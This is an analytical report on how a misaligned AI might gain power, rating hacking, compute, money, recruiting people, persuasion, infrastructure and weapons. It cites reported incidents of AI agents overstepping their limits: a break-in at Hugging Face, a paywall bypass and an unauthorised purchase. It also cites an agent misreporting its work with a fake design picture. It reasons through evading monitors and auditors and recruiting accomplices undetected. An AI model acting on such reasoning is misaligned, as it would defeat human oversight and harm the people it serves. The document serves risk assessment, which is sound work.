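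A misaligned AI inside the company would have more resources, if it could avoid detection. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, though METR has not verified this. Large experiments would still be hard to hide because other researchers want the same computers.

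The AI might not need to hide its research. Its developer would gladly give it the computers to build a more capable successor, and the AI could try to pass on its own objectives to that successor. That would be difficult, since training can produce goals that nobody intended, and the AI would face this problem just as its developer did. A misaligned AI might even avoid building a successor because the successor could become a rival with different goals.

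### Would a system use these mechanisms to gain power?

A wave of AI-assisted cybercrime is poor evidence about the goals of AI systems, because the goals behind the attacks belong to people. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient, but unlikely to change their goals. The attacks help to show what AI can do and how weak many defences are. They may understate what the best systems could do, since many criminals use cheap models, or overstate what a system could do alone, since people still choose the targets and collect the money.

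Incidents in which nobody asked for a break-in are more informative. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the most serious one, in which OpenAI models under internal test broke into Hugging Face in an incident that lasted several days. Bot Mutiny also reports a much smaller case, which Anthropic has confirmed. Without being asked, Claude got past a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia for an internal statistics project. It did not access any individual voter's records.

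Cases like these support the idea that agents will break rules to get something useful, which is the core of instrumental convergence. They offer much less support for the idea that an agent would keep gaining access after finishing its task. An AI that wants to finish a statistics project has no further use for the computers once the project is done.

Self-copying requires a more lasting motive. Artificial tests offer some evidence that models try to preserve themselves, which is one reason to make a copy. But an AI would have reason to run copies for months mainly if its goals lasted that long, and 80,000 Hours found no substantial evidence of such goals.

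There is less evidence still that an AI would do research in order to gain power. The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic do research because it is their job. An honest agent and one waiting for an opportunity to gain power could have the same success rate, so a higher rate would not distinguish them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but more capable models may need a new assessment.

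### Ratings for December 2026

Hacking has two rows because the assessment depends so much on the target. The compute row assumes that a frontier model tries to run copies of itself outside its developer's systems, that the developer guards the model's weights, and that cloud companies check their customers. The capability enhancement row assumes that a model secretly does its own research inside a company that monitors it.

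| Mechanism | Could it? | Would it? | Would it succeed? | Scale of harm | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking a company with poor security | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Limited | Easy |
| Hacking well-defended banks and power companies | Moderate | Moderate | Mixed | Catastrophic | Hard |
| Compute | Mixed | Moderate | Weak | Limited | Hard |
| Capability enhancement | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Limited | Hard |

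Hacking gets only "moderate" for propensity despite real incidents, because the agents had narrow aims and did not try to gain lasting power. The rating for well-defended targets is "mixed" because the evidence conflicts. Good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen by late November, but a week later the agency was responding to models that had solved a range with no planted flaw. The attackers in the earlier cases mostly had weaker models, so the finding about good practice may not hold for long.

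The severity of hacking also depends on the target. A small company can usually restore its systems, while a long blackout across Europe and the United States could cost trillions of dollars. But an AI that hacked thousands of small companies at once could do far more damage than the first row suggests.

An AI does little harm just by gaining computing power or improving its own capabilities, but either could make other mechanisms much more effective. A system that had greatly improved its own abilities, for example, might be able to break into banks and power companies that current systems can't.

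## Assessing money, human labour, persuasion and political influence

An AI could get money by stealing it, earning it, investing or persuading someone to hand it over. Gaining money, human labour or social influence depends on how people respond, and people can refuse, ask questions or call the police. Researchers have run large tests of AI's ability to do paid work and change opinions, but they know much less about whether an AI could recruit an accomplice or steer a government.

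### Paid work

An AI that sold its work could pay for the computers it runs on. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measure of how much paid work AI can do. It uses 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers, had already completed in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent's automation rate is the percentage of projects on which it does at least as well as the professional, meaning that a reasonable client would accept its work.

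In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a rate of 41.3% in November. Better models probably explain only part of the increase. In the July test, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for its rivals.

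The automation rate counts projects regardless of price, so it can overstate earnings. Manus earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because it succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. Profit also depends on the cost of each attempt. If an AI had a 41.3% chance of success on any project and spent $150 per attempt, then at the median price of $200 it would bring in an average of $83 per attempt, a loss of $67. At $630, roughly the average price, it would bring in $260, a profit of $110. Competition would reduce that profit, since clients could rent the same model themselves.

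An AI running its own business would also have to find clients, discuss their needs and handle complaints, but Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required client contact or teamwork. The research institute Epoch AI comes closer to testing a real job by giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

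Some clients might pay for bad work without realising it. On one 3D-modelling project in the index, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of its design, and only someone who opened the design file could have discovered the fake. When the index's organisers tried using AI to grade the projects, the AI overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. A business that used AI to check its freelancers' work could make the same mistake.

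### An owner's money and an AI's own

The index shows what an AI could earn for somebody else. The client pays the agent's operator, who decides how to spend the money. A trading program can make its owner a billion dollars without gaining any power itself. To gain power from money, an AI has to influence how people spend it, spend it without permission, or hold it where nobody else can take it back.

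Many agents can already spend other people's money. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. The unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's earlier Operator agent shows that an agent with permission to shop can spend money without approval. But the user can see the charge, dispute it and disconnect the account. An AI that took $5 from each of a million users could pay to run ten copies of itself for a year at the list prices used earlier, but each of those users would have a reason to complain.

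Holding money independently is harder. Banks check their customers' identities, and models struggled with identity checks in 2025. A person could open an account for the AI, but could then empty it or go to the police.

Theft could bring in far more than freelance work. In one example from 80,000 Hours, hackers stole $624 million from the cryptocurrency service Ronin Network, and nobody noticed for six days. The sum is more than 4,000 times the combined value of all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. But victims of theft want their money back, so a thief may find it hard to spend a large sum openly.

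The case that an AI could gain money by investing rests mostly on argument. Automated systems already trade huge sums for their owners, and they have sometimes caused sudden market crashes. An AI investing for itself would need starting capital and would be trading against companies that have their own AI, so being much better than human investors might not be enough.

### Getting people to act

Each way of getting human help gives people a different reason to cooperate and a different way to expose the AI:

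| Method | Why the person cooperates | How it could expose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | They want the money | Payments leave records, and a strange job makes people ask who wants it done |
| Promises | They expect wealth, health or power later | People complain when the reward doesn't arrive |
| Persuasion | They come to share the aim, or a false version of it | Anyone who refuses has heard the request and can report it |
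| Coercion | They fear what will happen if they refuse | Victims have a strong reason to seek help |

Paying for ordinary work is probably the safest method for the AI, because the worker doesn't need to know what the work is for. A courier can deliver a parcel without knowing why the customer wants it. To build their index, Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers online and bought 550 samples of past work at an average of $41 each, or about $23,000 in total. This doesn't show that an AI could do the same, because they were people hiring openly for a legitimate purpose. But much of this kind of hiring consists of posting adverts, reading replies and sending payments, which an agent with email and a payment account could plausibly do.

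If the work is illegal or alarming, a worker who realises what it is for can demand more money, refuse or inform the police. Promises and coercion become less reliable over time, because people expect to see the promised reward and victims of coercion may find a way out. An AI that depended on human helpers for years would have to keep all of them quiet.

### Changing opinions

Persuasion is the best-studied mechanism in this group. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models. The model tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement out of 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

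On average, the models moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

The researchers also compared ways of making a model more persuasive:

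- Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%. In the most successful method, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the person's mind.
- Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect by 27% compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.
- Using ten times as much computing power to train the model added about 1.6 points.
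- Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point.

The last result is surprising because many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting each person's weaknesses. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. The most persuasive models instead produced a large number of factual claims, many of them wrong. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a different model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

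Extra training could make an AI with little computing power more persuasive. It raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. However, a version of GPT-4o chose the small model's replies, so the whole system was larger than the small model alone.

People are harder to move when they already have firm views. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in a national election. In the American experiment, which had over 2,300 participants, supporters of the opposing candidate moved by roughly two to four points out of 100, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. That is more than video adverts usually achieve. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them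 (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results may not carry over to ordinary politics.

### From a changed opinion to an accomplice

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act, which takes more effort than agreeing with a statement. The main test in their two experiments, which had 14,779 participants, was whether people would sign a real petition with their name and email address. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

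The effects on more demanding actions were much smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave an average of eight pence more to the organisation behind the petition. They could also raise money for it by clicking a screen up to 100 times, and the AI got them to click only 2.3 more times. Even that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded one petition about child poverty.

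The versions of the AI that changed opinions most differed from those that collected the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The AI was good at getting sympathisers to act, which is easier than getting opponents to change sides and campaign for the cause.

An accomplice would have to do far more than sign a petition. They might have to risk prison, keep a secret from their family and continue for months. Researchers can't responsibly test such behaviour under realistic conditions, a problem Uuk and colleagues warned about for dangerous behaviours in general.

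An AI seeking accomplices needs to persuade only a few unusually willing people, not the average person. If one person in 100,000 would willingly help, a system with ten million users would have 100 potential accomplices. But it would be difficult to find them without alerting everyone else. Suppose that one in 20 of the people it approaches agrees to help and one in 50 reports it. To recruit five accomplices, it would have to approach about 100 people, and there would be only a 13% chance that none of them reported it. An AI that judged character better could approach fewer people, and the authorities might ignore a single strange report. Even so, recruiting accomplices in secret looks much riskier than hiring people for ordinary jobs.

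### Elections and everyday chatbots

A chatbot that talks with millions of people seems well placed to influence an election. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. That attempt was so crude that people noticed it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler form of persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

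Researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told some participants' chatbots to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks later, opinions had moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Among other participants, who had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly, opinions moved by 0.49 points. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open argument would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the hidden one by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

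Participants rarely encountered the hidden arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it do so, although the researchers had added features that encouraged people to talk about economics. Participants who had more conversations that mentioned it were no more persuaded than others, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. The same models could persuade people, since they changed opinions substantially in a separate test where they argued openly.

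Participants also rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that suspicion can also weaken later attempts at persuasion. An AI that tried harder to persuade people would reach more of them but would also be easier to detect.

This is the most realistic evidence available, and it suggests that the survey experiments overstate what AI could achieve politically. But it doesn't set an upper limit, because Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot cautious instructions and no special training. Even a one-point shift could decide a close election. They argue that independent auditors could detect hidden persuasion by regularly asking chatbots the same questions. That would work well against a company that had changed its chatbot's instructions, but it might work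 less well against an AI that could tell auditors from ordinary users.

### Lobbying, institutions and leaders

Most of the evidence on other kinds of political influence comes from human behaviour. Russia's interference in the 2016 US election shows that outsiders can enter another country's political debate, but not that they can control the election result.

Lobbying has a clearer human parallel, because companies win changes to laws and regulations. They can offer politicians donations, jobs in their districts and expert help with complicated subjects. An AI could provide the expertise cheaply, but it would need money or human allies to provide donations and jobs. Politicians would also hear from the AI's opponents, who could use AI to prepare their own case.

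An AI might find it easier to weaken institutions than to convince people of a particular claim. To slow down a government's response, it would only have to spread enough confusion, whichever false stories people believed. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, about 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive setups. This gives the idea some indirect support, because a large persuasion campaign could spread many falsehoods even if nobody intended it to. How much this would damage a real institution is unknown.

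An AI could gain the most by backing a particular leader. A politician who used an AI to win elections or monitor rivals would have a reason to protect it from regulators. Davidson finds that humans and AIs would use similar methods to seize power, so the comparison with human plotters is more useful here than it is for lobbying. The plan's weakness is that a leader with enough power to protect the AI may also be able to replace it.

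### The power of being useful

Providing valuable goods and services, the peaceful means that Carlsmith mentions, is arguably the strongest mechanism in the group. Hidden persuasion makes users suspicious, theft creates victims, and any accomplice could inform on the AI. Useful work has the opposite effect, since people give a good worker more tasks, more access and less supervision. They may also defend the AI against critics.

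The trend in paid work supports this argument. A rise in the automation rate from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months gives businesses a strong reason to hand over more work to AI, whatever its goals. None of the persuasion experiments shows people giving an AI nearly as much influence.

The counterargument is that people can stop using an AI even if it is useful. A company can cancel its subscription, remove an agent's access to the bank account or switch to a rival's model. Similarly, a firm's owners can dismiss even a brilliant accountant who knows everything about its money. On this view, usefulness gives an AI access to power that belongs to other people, who can withdraw that access.

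That reply is right about a single customer with other suppliers available. It is weaker when stopping is hard. A company that gave up its agents while its competitors kept theirs could go out of business, so its managers might keep using them despite doubts. In the freight case, the ports could have withdrawn from the scheduling system easily in the first month, but not after they had lost the staff who could do the work. Switching suppliers also gives little protection if all the suppliers' models have the same fault. Being useful is therefore a very good way for an AI to gain access, but it gives the AI lasting power only if something else prevents people from withdrawing that access.

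### Ratings for money, labour and influence

These ratings assume a frontier model in December 2026, users who check their bank statements, banks that verify customers' identities, and a country with competitive elections and a free press. Money and human labour each have two rows because their easy and difficult versions differ so much.

| Mechanism | Could it? | Would it? | Would it succeed? | Scale of harm | Reversibility |
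|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending small sums from users' accounts | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Limited | Easy |
| Building up money of its own | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Limited | Hard |
| Hiring people for ordinary work | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Limited | Easy |
| Recruiting people for secret, illegal work | Weak | Weak | Weak | Limited | Hard |
| Social influence | Moderate | Weak | Mixed | Catastrophic | Hard |

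The ratings for propensity are low because neither the persuasion experiments nor the Remote Labor Index shows that an AI would seek money or followers on its own initiative. Researchers told the models in the persuasion experiments what to argue, and clients told the agents in the Remote Labor Index what to make. Operator's purchase is better evidence because nobody had asked for it, but the agent was trying to help with its user's shopping.

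Social influence is rated "mixed" on success because AI has been persuasive in surveys but had very little effect in everyday use. Its severity rating reflects the harm a badly chosen government could do, such as starting a war, and the years voters might have to wait to remove it. The harm from secret helpers is rated "limited" only because the table rates each mechanism alone. A few people with access to a laboratory or a weapons factory could do things for an AI that no amount of money or persuasion would achieve by itself.

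## Assessing infrastructure, new technology and weapons

An AI would need fewer human helpers if machines ran more of the physical world. A worker told to open a valve can refuse or report the request, but a computer-controlled valve opens for anyone with the right access. Physical work is also the main obstacle to developing new technology and obtaining weapons, so the three mechanisms in this group depend heavily on how much of that work still needs people.

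### Automated infrastructure

An AI could gain power through infrastructure by disrupting it or by using it. Disrupting it is easier, because one failure can stop everything that relies on the broken part. For example, 80,000 Hours mentions a Russian hack that caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2016. The power came back after about an hour, partly because staff could still operate the equipment by hand. A grid with fewer staff and no manual controls would be harder to restore.

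To use infrastructure, an AI has to control a whole chain of production. Building a single robot takes motors, batteries, chips and metal parts, usually from different companies, and vehicles to transport them. Wherever a step needs a person, the AI has to hire, persuade or deceive someone. In the freight case, the copies could send a ship to any port, but they could not unload it without dockers.

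As of 2026, automation is widespread but rarely complete. Driverless cars carry passengers in several cities, though people still clean and repair the cars. Most factory robots repeat a fixed task in a fixed place. In biology, GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early cases in which AI directs the design of experiments while people do the laboratory work. Automated laboratories are still at an early stage.

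Software also limits what robots can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that leading AI systems struggled to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in long tasks. A robot sent to repair a flooded substation would need to do both. Newer models are much better at long tasks, at least on computers.

Robots could also become common quickly. 80,000 Hours thinks that a huge AI workforce might make drastic progress in robotics and expand mass production in surprisingly little time. The time needed depends on how fast production can double. Suppose the world has 10,000 general-purpose robots, which help to build more. Their number would reach a billion in almost 17 years if it doubled every year, but in just over four years if it doubled every three months. The doubling time depends on mines and factories as well as robot design, so better software alone might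 not shorten it much.

### From an idea to a device

AI has made some of its most striking scientific advances in mathematics, where checking a proof doesn't require a laboratory. It has also contributed to biology. Google DeepMind scientists won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported using generative AI to design a synthetic virus. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, call this the first use of the technology to create an organism not seen in nature.

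Both biological advances relied on a great deal of human work. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades working out by experiment, and somebody still has to make a virus after it has been designed on a computer. An AI developing a new device in secret would have to find its own data, equipment and workers.

Experiments also take time that faster thinking can't save. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of experiments, one after another, and each round takes one day of thinking and 13 days of waiting for results. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person shortens the project only from 280 days to about 260. If it also chooses its experiments well enough to need half as many rounds, the project takes about 130 days. In this example, choosing experiments well saves far more time than thinking faster.

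An AI could run many experiments at once, but only if none depends on another's result, and doing so would take more equipment and materials. It could replace some experiments with computer simulations if it trusted their accuracy, but in a new field, checking their accuracy usually requires experiments.

These delays matter less to an AI that can wait or that works openly. Companies and universities already want new technology and will supply the laboratories. The AI would then have difficulty gaining control of the results, which belong to someone else.

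### RAND's study of extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician set out to disprove its hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

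They asked whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try. Only the death of every human counted, so a scenario that destroyed civilisation but left survivors was not enough. They examined three threats that people commonly regard as existential. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes the report's verdict on each:

| Scenario | What the AI would have to do | RAND's conclusion |
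|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Cause the use of nuclear weapons on a scale that left no survivors | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Obtain and release them, then reach the communities that had isolated themselves | Not clear whether extinction is likely, but impossible to rule out |
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | Organise the mass production of powerful greenhouse gases and hide it | A true extinction threat, but unclear how AI would help to cause it |

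Much of the reasoning concerns how many people there are and how widely they are spread. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, which is too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's farmland. Vermeer expects some people to survive the nuclear winter as well. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places near the poles, but much stronger greenhouse gases might not.

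RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked even one of the four would fail. But he thinks it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

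The study shows that extinction is much harder to cause than a casual reader might suppose, and it is often cited as reassuring. But its findings do not clearly support RAND's hypothesis, and the report calls geoengineering a "potential falsification" of it. The study also assesses each method separately, while a capable adversary might combine them, and the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

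RAND's claim that an AI would need to intend extinction to cause it depends on people still being in charge. RAND argues that nobody could accidentally change the climate enough to cause extinction, because they would have to hide the work from human observers. If AI systems already controlled industry and government, they would not need to hide it, and they might make the planet uninhabitable through indifference. Carlsmith includes this under destructive capacity.

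### What AI adds to biological risk

Biological weapons are the most closely studied part of this mechanism. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it is difficult to assess how much material barriers still hinder people.

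AI helps novices with biology tasks that can be done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for one kind of virus experiment, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

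The best test of laboratory work gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks resembling the production of a virus. Half could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, and the other half could use only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

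These percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. People with AI got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI might make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, though their range includes no benefit.

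Better models would help if people did poorly in the trial because the models gave bad advice, but might not help much if people lacked practical skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the conversations and found that the models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Nobody has repeated the full trial with newer models, so the size of the improvement is unknown. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that security experts risk relying too much on people's inexperience as a barrier.

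These studies measure how much AI helps an unskilled person, which matters most for terrorism. A power-seeking AI, by contrast, may have expert knowledge but be unable to do the physical work itself. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented technical steps, but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity and could not automate the whole process. An AI might avoid the novices' problems by hiring a skilled laboratory worker, but a skilled worker is also more likely to realise what the work is for.

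The trials with novices also provide little evidence about the worst possible outcome. GovAI distinguishes between giving more people access to existing capabilities, which makes attacks more likely, and raising the limit of what experts can achieve, which could make the worst attack more severe. RAND's pathogen scenario would require something far beyond what a novice could copy.

Real cases so far involve people using AI. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases since December in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic did not consider them evidence of an imminent threat and noted that intent is hard to determine because the same research can be beneficial or harmful. Bettelheim and Owens also report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% thought that AI already meaningfully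 increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will within two to three years.

Restricting what customers can ask a model helps prevent misuse, but it might not stop a misaligned model from using what it already knows. Some other defences would work against both. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) draws on a RAND exercise about AI-aided biological threats and proposes better disease surveillance and early warning, which would support the same rapid response whether a person or an AI planned the outbreak.

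### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

RAND considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war: a government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, points out that RAND regards deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. RAND's only reassurance is that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

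In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement addresses the danger of handing the decision to AI, but a human with full authority can still act on false information. Time pressure makes deception more dangerous, since a leader who believes missiles are minutes away has little chance to check whether this is true.

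Autonomous weapons can choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Human soldiers sometimes refuse orders, and a ruler whose army will not fire on a crowd may lose power. An AI that controlled enough autonomous weapons would not face that obstacle.

But a drone that chooses its own targets and needs no pilot still needs people to charge, load and repair it. A reader of the 2022 article by 80,000 Hours observed that nearly all military equipment had some manual components, but accepted that this might change. An AI that seized a fleet of drones might therefore have only hours or days to use them. The danger would be greater if many weapons shared the same software, because a single flaw could expose all of them at once.

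### From a threat to extinction

The same weapon can lead to very different outcomes, so a single severity rating for destructive capacity would hide more than it revealed. An argument for one outcome does not establish the next:

- A threat has to be credible. Governments must believe that the AI has the weapon, will use it if they refuse, and will hold back if they agree. The AI also has to reveal that it exists, which ends the advantage of secrecy.
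- A mass-casualty attack requires a weapon that works and a way past the people guarding against it.
- The collapse of states requires damage that governments cannot repair. Covid-19 killed millions of people without destroying a single state. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and most of its kingdoms survived. Modern countries may be more fragile because their cities depend on electricity and distant supplies of food.
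- Extinction requires something that also kills the survivors, including those in hiding.

A successful threat could still have worse long-term consequences than a mass-casualty attack. Humanity could recover from losing a million people, but it might never regain control of its weapons and industry after surrendering them to an AI.

The Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar point against RAND, arguing that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

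Rotterdam is a favourable example because Germany had already invaded with an army and the Dutch knew whom to surrender to. Britain fought on after bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians there in 1940 and 1941, so no fixed share of deaths makes a country give up. But the Observatory is right that RAND examined a much harder task than taking control. RAND's findings are evidence about extinction and do little to show that people could resist disempowerment.

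The reply is weaker on how an AI would take control. It suggests that AI might manipulate beliefs through the media, hack banks and hire people, but doesn't examine the obstacles to any of these. One commenter complained that the reply offered no concrete example of a method RAND had missed.

### Would an AI destroy what it depends on?

An AI depends on people to power, cool and repair its computers. The reader who commented on military equipment concluded that an AI would lose a war fought in 2022 because "it needs electricity to live and we don't". The same dependence is a problem for RAND's pathogen scenario, because if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI needs would almost certainly shut down, possibly before the AI could reach the survivors.

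An AI would depend on people more urgently for power than for chips. Without workers or fuel deliveries, many power stations would stop within days or weeks. But if 5% of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, it would take between 13 and 14 years to lose half of them. An AI with its own solar panels and batteries might therefore survive for years, but it would still need robots to maintain them and eventually a way to make chips, which is one of the most complicated kinds of manufacturing.

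Defenders of the extinction argument can reply that the AI would wait, showing the strategic patience that 80,000 Hours describes. But while it waited, developers might discover its intentions, retrain it or replace it with a newer model that has different goals. An AI that expected to be replaced next year might prefer a risky attempt now or no attempt at all.

A power-seeking AI could also help to automate power stations, mines and factories first. It could do this openly, because companies would pay for the work. People could watch every step and still not see a threat, since a fully automated power station looks the same whether or not the AI running it is loyal. But full automation would require robots far more capable than those of 2026, and governments could require critical sites to keep human staff and manual controls.

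Coercion doesn't require such robots. An AI could leave people alive and force or pay them to keep the machines running, as occupying armies have done with local workers. These workers could also sabotage the machines or go on strike, so the AI would have to watch them closely or treat them well enough that few wanted to resist.

The objection is therefore strong against an early attempt at extinction by an AI that wants to survive, but weak against disempowerment, where people stay alive and keep working. It also weakens as automation spreads. Finally, it assumes that the AI knows it depends on people. An AI that wrongly believed it could manage without them might destroy both humanity and itself.

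### Ratings for December 2026

These ratings assume a frontier model in December 2026, human control over nuclear launches, and suppliers and laboratories that check who they work with. The table has separate rows for interrupting infrastructure and for using it, and destructive capacity has a row for each kind of weapon.

| Mechanism | Could it? | Would it? | Would it succeed? | Scale of harm | Reversibility |
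|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting a power grid | Moderate | Weak | Mixed | Catastrophic | Hard |
| Running a whole supply chain without people | Weak | Weak | Weak | Limited | Hard |
| Developing new technology in secret | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Limited | Hard |
| Biological weapons | Mixed | Weak | Weak | Catastrophic, perhaps global | Hard, perhaps permanent |
| Nuclear weapons | Weak | Weak | Weak | Catastrophic | Hard |
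| Autonomous weapons | Weak | Weak | Weak | Limited | Hard |

Biological weapons are rated "mixed" on capability because models do well on computer-based tasks, while the one large laboratory trial found no significant benefit. Their severity rating includes "perhaps global" because RAND could not rule out extinction. Autonomous weapons are rated "limited" on the assumption that an AI could seize only part of one country's stock before the weapons ran out of power or ammunition.

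All the propensity ratings are weak because they rest on argument alone. In Anthropic's five cases, people chose the aims. The other weak ratings for nuclear weapons are partly due to secrecy, since outsiders cannot test how well launch systems would withstand a capable AI.

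## Checking the list for overlaps, dependence and gaps

After rating every mechanism, an analyst still has to check the list, because two entries may describe the same act, one mechanism may not work without another, and something important may be missing. Overlaps make the danger look bigger than it is, gaps make it look smaller, and ignoring dependence can do either.

### Counting each act once

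Suppose an AI breaks into a bank's computers and steals $3 million. The theft fits under both hacking and financial resources. If the analyst enters it in both rows, anyone who adds up the losses will get $6 million.

We can prevent this by filing each act under the obstacle the AI had to overcome and noting separately what it gained. Here the obstacle was the bank's cyber defences, so the theft counts as hacking. If the AI had talked a clerk into making the transfer, the obstacle would have been the clerk's judgement, and the theft would belong under human labour. Money an AI earns by selling its work stays under financial resources.

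Some acts involve two obstacles. For example, an AI might trick an employee into revealing a password and then use it to enter a network. The analyst can record these as steps in different rows, but should enter the loss only at the step where it happens.

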